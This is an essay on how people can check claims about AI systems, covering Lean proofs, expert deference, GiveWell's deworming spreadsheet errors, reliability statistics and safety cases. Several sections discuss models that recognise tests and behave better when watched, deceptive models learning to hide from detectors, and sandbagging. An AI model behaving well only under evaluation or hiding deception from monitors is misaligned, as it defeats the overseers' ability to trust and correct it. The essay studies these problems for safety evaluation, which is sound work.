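A reader can sometimes accept an AI's mathematical proof without trusting the AI. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careless or dishonest. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but anyone can rerun the check and compare the result with those from independently written checkers.

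The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a theorem that is correct in Lean but differs from the one she announces. She may also define an object so strictly that nothing fits the definition, and then she can prove anything about it.

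Finding such mistakes takes a person who knows the subject. She can skip the proof, but she has to read the statement, the definitions behind it, and Lean's list of the assumptions the proof uses. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who wasn't certain of one of his own proofs, asked for help checking it in Lean. The team that finished checking it in 2022 also proved simple, familiar facts about its formal definitions, so that other mathematicians could see that the definitions matched the intended concepts.

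In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. The Next Web reports that many come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can check the proof with Lean's kernel and rely on an expert to compare the formal statement with the announced theorem. Otherwise, somebody has to follow the whole argument.

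Comparing a statement takes far less work than reading a full proof. Suppose, using invented figures, that an expert needs two hours to compare a statement and two weeks to read a proof. She could compare 722 statements in about 36 working weeks, but reading 722 proofs would take her about 30 years. Even a perfect set of Lean proofs wouldn't show which results are new or interesting. That requires the kind of judgement the agents lacked when they wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues.

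Few safety claims can be checked like this, because nobody has written a formal statement of "this model will not sabotage its users" that a kernel could test. Evaluators mostly have to watch what the model does.

### When the model recognises the test

A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

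Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. These models are more than a year old. Kirgis and colleagues now consider it increasingly infeasible to hide a test from a capable model, and they told their agents about the evaluation.

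If a model recognises a test, behaving well in it doesn't rule out worse behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If it can't tell tests from real use, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of similar situations. If it recognised 800 of the tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use, only the other 200 count as evidence, and the limit rises to 1.5%. Evaluators usually can't do this calculation, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

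Training can make the problem worse, because a method that improves a model's behaviour in tests may do so by teaching it to recognise when it is being tested. When Chen and colleagues worked on larger models, they therefore rejected methods that increased this recognition.

Asking the model whether it is safe doesn't help much. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so a safe model and an unsafe one might give the same answer. Records of real use are better evidence, although they may contain few of the situations that evaluators worry about.

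### Handing over the safety research

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argues that people should prepare to hand safety research over to AI. He imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person who can't keep up presses "approve". That person is still in charge on paper, but her oversight adds little. Clymer compares a handover with realistic human oversight, in which people make mistakes and leak secrets, and argues that it would be safer if two conditions hold:

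1. The agents are more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters to the task.
2. The agents are more trustworthy than those people, and will probably remain as safe during the task as they appeared in tests.

A developer could test the agents' capability by using them for months and trying hard to make them fail. It could also leave one year's safety research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify, since a model that recognises tests might behave well only until the handover. He would look for evidence that the agents aren't faking good behaviour, and add controls that could contain them if they were. He also suggests having each generation of agents test a slightly more capable one on slightly harder tasks, to avoid a sudden leap from easy tests to work nobody can evaluate.

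A handover can be partial. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers deferring fully to AI on some tasks while keeping it under control on others. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. The minister could believe an AI's report on the forty transcripts and still decide for herself whether to approve the model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, asked Clymer how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Training rewards whatever the judges approve, so it may teach the AI to exploit the flaws in their judgement.

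Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 safety plans, 10 of which would work. The judges approve nine of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones, so only about 15% of the approved plans would work. If further training makes the bad plans more persuasive and the judges start approving 20% of them, that share falls to about 4%. The judges would see more plans they liked and might conclude that the AI was improving. A Lean kernel doesn't have this weakness, because persuasive writing can't make it accept an invalid step.

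Clymer replied that he would train agents to imitate how careful people revise their views in response to evidence, instead of teaching them people's current opinions. After enough work, such agents might reach better conclusions than their trainers. This seems more promising than rewarding agreement, but someone still has to judge whether an agent is revising its views sensibly or has only learned to appear to.

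Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked what a developer should do after catching a model planning to deceive people. Training the model until the signs disappear may only teach it to hide them. Another commenter suggested discarding the model and training a new one by a different method, using the detector only to choose between models. That should keep the detector useful for longer, but not indefinitely. If every method produces a deceptive model and the detector misses 1 in 50 of them, a developer that tries 50 methods has a 64% chance of ending up with one that passes.

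## Which claims must be checked directly, and by whom?

AI readers make some checks easier, but nobody can check everything, so people still have to choose which claims to examine and who should examine them. One view is that most people should leave nearly all of this to experts.

The philosopher Michael Huemer defends that view in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). Suppose someone can use only one of two measuring instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. She should use the better one, even if the worse one is her own eyes. Huemer thinks an ordinary person who weighs the arguments in a public controversy is like the worse instrument, because the experts know more and have spent far longer on the question.

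Huemer argues that if the experts agree, an amateur who thinks the question through either reaches the same answer and gains nothing, or reaches a different one and is probably wrong. If they disagree, people who know a lot about the question have failed to settle it, so she has little reason to trust her own answer and should suspend judgement. Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking and tells his professor that he has settled an old dispute in ethics. Few professors would adopt the student's conclusion just because he had reached it, and Huemer sees no reason for the student to trust his method if it isn't reliable enough to convince them.

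An amateur could combine her own impression with the experts' opinions. Huemer grants that an ideal reasoner would benefit from the extra information, but he thinks real people give their own impressions too much weight.

Some experimental evidence supports his pessimism. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, asked people to judge recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, the study involved 3,006 people, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. For instance, if 30 in 100 people believed a story without searching, about 36 in 100 would believe it after searching. Four repetitions gave consistent results.

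The effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so the effect was not limited to falsehoods. But these participants were collecting more testimony, some of which probably repeated the story they were trying to check, rather than checking it directly. The experiment is a good reason for the minister not to spend an evening searching for articles about the model, but it has no bearing on whether an engineer should read the forty transcripts.

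### A spreadsheet that took months to find

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reckons in *Minimal-trust investigations* that 99% of what he believes rests on trust, and he thinks this is reasonable. But he recommends occasionally suspending that trust and studying a single question closely enough to keep up with the experts on it.

He did this with the claim that insecticide-treated nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. When he read the original trials, he found that some researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used their nets, which charities don't do. The last randomised trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Some people told GiveWell that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but in at least one case their figures were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria.

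The case for nets held up fairly well after all this work, but a figure GiveWell cited for deworming (treating children for intestinal worms) held up less well. It came from a major report on global health, whose sponsors included the World Bank and the World Health Organization. The report put the cost of deworming at $3.41 for each year of healthy life saved, which made it the second-best buy in the report. An article in The Lancet also cited the figure.

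GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) describes how staff tried to reproduce the estimate. They wrote to six scholars over several months before obtaining the unpublished spreadsheet behind it. The spreadsheet contained five errors, and correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43, nearly a hundred times the original figure.

Almost all the benefit in the original calculation came from curing one symptom, a mental impairment caused by roundworm. In the spreadsheet, about 22% of Latin American children had this impairment, and it was rated nearly as severe as blindness. Those children would have lost 11.2 million years of healthy life annually, whereas the official figure for all the harm roundworm did to them was 31,000. Whoever made the spreadsheet had counted children at risk as ill and had mixed up two population sizes. An official table had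 also swapped the severity ratings of two symptoms.

By GiveWell's own best estimate of $30 to $80, the published figure was too low by a factor of roughly 9 to 23. The error in the calculation was hundredfold, but the corrected calculation still left out some long-term benefits, so deworming isn't necessarily a hundred times worse than people thought.

Huemer's argument favours deferring to experts, but he makes an exception for cases where they have not seriously examined the question. The chapter containing the figure had 18 authors, including many leading specialists, yet GiveWell inferred that no worm specialist had independently gone through the calculation, because a specialist would have noticed the errors. Anyone who deferred to the 18 authors was relying on a check that apparently nobody had made. GiveWell's staff didn't have to set their own judgement against the specialists',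 because the people who had produced the estimate reviewed GiveWell's work and confirmed the major errors.

Huemer and Karnofsky agree that most people should defer on most questions. They disagree mainly about how often somebody should check and who can usefully do it. Huemer is thinking of ordinary people forming opinions on subjects like gun control, while Karnofsky is thinking of someone who will spend months on a narrow question and write to the people who produced the numbers.

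Karnofsky also uses his rare checks to decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject closely, finds people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. This is useful in AI safety, where it is often unclear who the experts are. The minister's adviser might study how the developer scored a single break-in, then see which evaluators discuss the scoring sensibly.

### Twenty hours to save thirty

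Whether a particular check is worth making depends on its cost and on how much good it is likely to do. Suppose a team of outside evaluators is about to spend 1,000 hours on a study that uses the developer's scoring script. If the script has a serious fault, the study is wasted. The team could examine the script first. This is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is false, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss the team would then avoid, and *c* is the cost of the check. If there is a 5% chance that the script is faulty, and a 20-hour check would find the fault 60% of the time, the expected saving is

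0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 hours.

The check takes 20 hours, so the team saves a net 10 hours on average. The team doesn't need to know *p* exactly, because the check saves time on average as long as the chance of a fault is above about 3.3%.

People easily overlook *d*. Reading Anthropic's mistaken prompt, for instance, could never have revealed that its hacking tests had an open internet connection. Such a check is worthless even if it takes only a minute. *L* can also be zero. If the minister has already decided to approve the model whatever anyone finds, checking the claim won't help her decide, although it may help somebody else.

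When the possible loss is a catastrophe, nearly every check passes this test, and the main limit becomes the number of people available to do the checking. Those people should start with the checks that save the most per hour of work. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the test network is open to the internet, and an engineer can find out in an hour with 95% reliability. If an open network would also waste 1,000 hours, that check saves 19 hours on average per hour of work, compared with 1.5 for the script. The engineer should check the network first, even though the script is more likely to be faulty.

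False alarms reduce the value of a check. If the check wrongly condemns a sound claim with probability *f*, and acting on that mistake costs *F*, the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*.

Suppose the team has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound script, and replacing it would take 100 hours. False alarms would waste 9.5 hours on average, bringing the average total to 29.5 hours and leaving almost no benefit from the check. Only 24% of the alarms would be genuine, so the team would do better to take a second look before replacing anything. If ten more hours were enough to show whether the script was sound, the team would need them only one time in eight, and the average total would be just over 21 hours.

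All these probabilities are guesses, but earlier checks can improve them. After GiveWell published its findings, a reader, Nick Beckstead, commented that he now saw a 10% chance that simple errors had made another of the report's highly rated estimates wrong by a factor of 100. Previously he might have said 3%. By the rule above, this made checking the next estimate about three times as valuable.

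GiveWell became very hesitant to give any weight to figures nobody could check, while Beckstead thought they were still worth something. GiveWell acknowledged that it had picked an unusually extreme figure, which was more likely than most to be wrong. Beckstead seems right about choosing between charities, where a rough figure is better than none. For a claim that a dangerous model is safe, though, it is reasonable to ask the developer for the calculation first.

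Another commenter, Will Crouch, warned against looking only for errors in one direction. One of the five corrections made deworming look better once GiveWell had fixed the main errors. Similarly, an evaluator who searches only for signs that a model is dangerous may miss errors that make it look more dangerous than it is.

### A thousand readers who each lose fifty hours

*L* grows with the number of people who rely on a claim. Suppose each reader of a benchmark score would lose 50 hours if it were wrong, and that *p*, *d* and *c* are the same as for the scoring script. Checking the score would save one reader 1.5 hours on average but take her 20 hours, so it isn't worthwhile for her alone. The same check would save a thousand readers 1,500 hours in total, and it becomes worthwhile once 14 people rely on the score.

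Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, a reader here has no good reason to check the claim herself, even if she is certain that nobody else will. Appealing to readers' sense of responsibility is therefore unlikely to work. If a thousand readers split the work, each would contribute 72 seconds, but somebody has to collect the contributions and choose the checker. A regulator, an industry fund or a professional association could do this, and would have to publish the result so that all thousand benefit.

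Publishing the underlying records also helps, because it lowers *c* for everyone. GiveWell spent much of its effort finding out how the authors had done the calculation, and would have saved months if they had posted the spreadsheet with the report. A developer could save outsiders similar work by releasing the scoring script and a sample of transcripts. The developer can usually check its own claims with the least effort, but it also has reasons to overlook faults. For important claims, it makes sense for the developer to supply the records and for someone else to examine them.

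### Who should check which claim

The right person to check a claim has the access and skill to find a fault, and little to gain from missing it. The table applies this rule to the seven types of claim. We inferred its entries from the rule and the cases in earlier sections, so they are not an established standard.

| Type of claim | Who should check directly | Who may defer | What would reopen the question |
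|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An outside evaluator who can compare the tested model and its safeguards with what customers get | Users, journalists and ministers, once the evaluator has published a dated comparison | A new checkpoint or changed safeguards |
| Test conditions | Whoever runs the test, working from the test machine, together with the supplier of the environment | People who use the results | A new set-up, or an incident at another of the supplier's customers |
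| Records | An auditor who chooses which records to see | Readers of the audit | A missing record, or a witness who contradicts one |
| Measurement | A second team that reruns some tasks and marks some answers by hand | Anyone whose decision would survive a modest error in the score | A score close to a danger mark, or a fault in the benchmark |
| Absence | People who did not make the first search, using planted examples | Anyone who could accept the highest rate the search leaves open | One confirmed case, or a kind of hiding that nobody planted |
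| Judgement | At least two reviewers who see all the evidence and reach their conclusions separately | The public, on what the evidence supports but not on how much risk to accept | A disagreement between reviewers, a failed assumption or a more capable model |
| Commitment | Anyone it affects, for the wording; later, someone with access to the company's records, for its conduct | Outsiders, on whether the company kept its word | A change of wording or a missed deadline |

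The minister needs to check little herself, though she still decides how much risk to run. Her adviser can find out in an afternoon which version of the model the developer tested, who read the transcripts, and whether that person works for the developer.

The table assumes that the right checker exists. For some claims, such as that a model would never sabotage its users, nobody may yet have a check with a high enough *d*. In that case, deferring to someone else wouldn't help. The minister can still reduce *L*, for example by approving the model for drafting letters on a computer with no access to taxpayers' records, where a false claim would do less damage.

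### More than a million years of testing

Some claims are out of reach even for a skilled checker with full access, because the failure in question is too rare for tests to rule out. Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of

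10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

before failing, or about 1.14 million years. A tester who wanted to see a single failure would have to expect to wait that long. With 10,000 computers running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Such a strict requirement can be reasonable for a widely used system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that one failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. People use AI models on a similar scale. A model that answers a billion requests a day and does something dangerous in one of every 10 million would give 100 dangerous answers a day. By the sampling arithmetic auditors use, evaluators would need about 30 million tests without a dangerous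 answer to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than one in 10 million.

A long period without trouble also supports less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who starts with no relevant knowledge of a program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 trouble-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Most people do know something about a program beforehand. But in one of the paper's examples, a tester who wants to claim after only 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million must already believe nearly as much before she starts.

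A good record with earlier products has a similar limit. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other information, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last ten models were all safe, the chance that the next one is safe is about 92%. Even this assumes that the next model resembles the others, but developers usually try to make each model more capable than the last.

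Testing software is cheaper than it was in 1993. Even then, Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers could establish very low failure rates for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system made one decision a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait of 1.14 million years would fall to 16 days. A large developer could probably afford 30 million short tests of an AI model.

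Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warn in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when tests become plentiful, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each result is correct. Suppose evaluators start with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and there is a 1% chance that their scoring script can't recognise the danger at all. Even an unlimited number of clean tests would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 0.1%, so the evaluators would have to check the script to lower it further.

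Developers often rely on several safeguards. The model may refuse a dangerous request, a filter may block the answer, and a monitor may alert the staff. If each safeguard missed one attack in 1,000 and the misses were independent, only one attack in a billion would get past all three. But independence is very hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. Engineers who assumed independence would expect two versions to fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would still probably show no joint failure.

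People working separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write 27 versions of the same program separately and tested them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

A developer who calls a risk "very low" should give a number, or at least a range. Tests might support a claim that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100. If the developer means below 1 in a million, most of the support has to come from elsewhere, such as an argument that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause a disaster. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" could mean either, so readers can't tell how much of the claim Anthropic's tests could support.

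Engineers have no complete solution to this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Many standards also require good working practices, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that there is little hard evidence of how much these practices help. They deny setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and the evidence. They suggest that if the evidence falls short, society can refuse to use the system or openly accept a higher risk for a time. Both are political decisions, and engineers shouldn't disguise them by claiming more than the tests support.

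### Laying out the argument

When tests alone can't establish a claim, somebody has to check the reasoning that leads from the tests to the claim. Engineers write this reasoning out in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

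*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It has five kinds of element:

- *Claims* are the statements the case has to support.
- *Arguments* connect each claim to the claims below it, either by dividing it into parts or by substituting another claim for it.
- *Warrants* state what each step depends on.
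- *Defeaters* are possibilities that would undo a claim.
- *Evidence*, such as test results, sits at the bottom.

The developer in the minister's example might claim that the model cannot break into the tax authority's network. Nobody wants to test this on the real network, so the developer instead claims that the model completed fewer than 10 of 40 break-ins on the mock network. The warrant is that the mock network is at least as easy to break into as the real one. The defeaters include a script that overlooks successes, a model that deliberately did badly, and a change to the model since the test. The evidence is the transcripts and the network records.

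A reader can test the reasoning without access to the model. At each step, she assumes the supporting evidence is true and asks whether the claim could still be false. Here it could, because the model completed three break-ins, so even perfect evidence wouldn't show that it "cannot" break in. The minister's adviser could notice this himself, and the developer would then have to weaken the claim or add another argument, perhaps about how the tax authority would detect an intruder.

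The same method works for claims of absence. To conclude from "reviewers found no sandbagging" that "the model does not sandbag", the developer must assume that the reviewers would have recognised sandbagging if they had seen it. An evaluator can test that assumption by planting examples of sandbagging and checking whether the reviewers recognise them. For a judgement such as "the risk is low", the evaluator can find the step that relies most on opinion and ask another expert about it.

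A safety case can still be poorly reasoned. Feakins and colleagues found one published safety case sketch that claimed a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The sketch cited evidence but gave no argument connecting it to the claim. They worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision somebody has already made. They also object that many AI safety cases start when the model is finished, and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Aircraft makers base their case for an engine's safety on decisions they made throughout its design, as well as on tests.

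Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development. This is a good answer for a company willing to delay or cancel a model because of what it finds. But an employee whose task is to show that a finished model is safe has little reason to look hard for defeaters. The company could ask an outside evaluator to write the part of the safety case that covers them.

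The RobotCorp case is more modest. Its conclusion is only that, once the company had put certain controls in place and gathered the evidence, someone could argue that the coding agent is safe to deploy. The conclusion is limited because the decision at that stage was whether to pay for more work. Readers can see from the case which evidence is still missing.

A safety case also reduces the work needed for later checks. If the developer replaces the model, the tax authority can look up which steps relied on tests of the old version and ask for those tests to be rerun on the new one. It would need to repeat the work on the mock network only if the real network had also changed.
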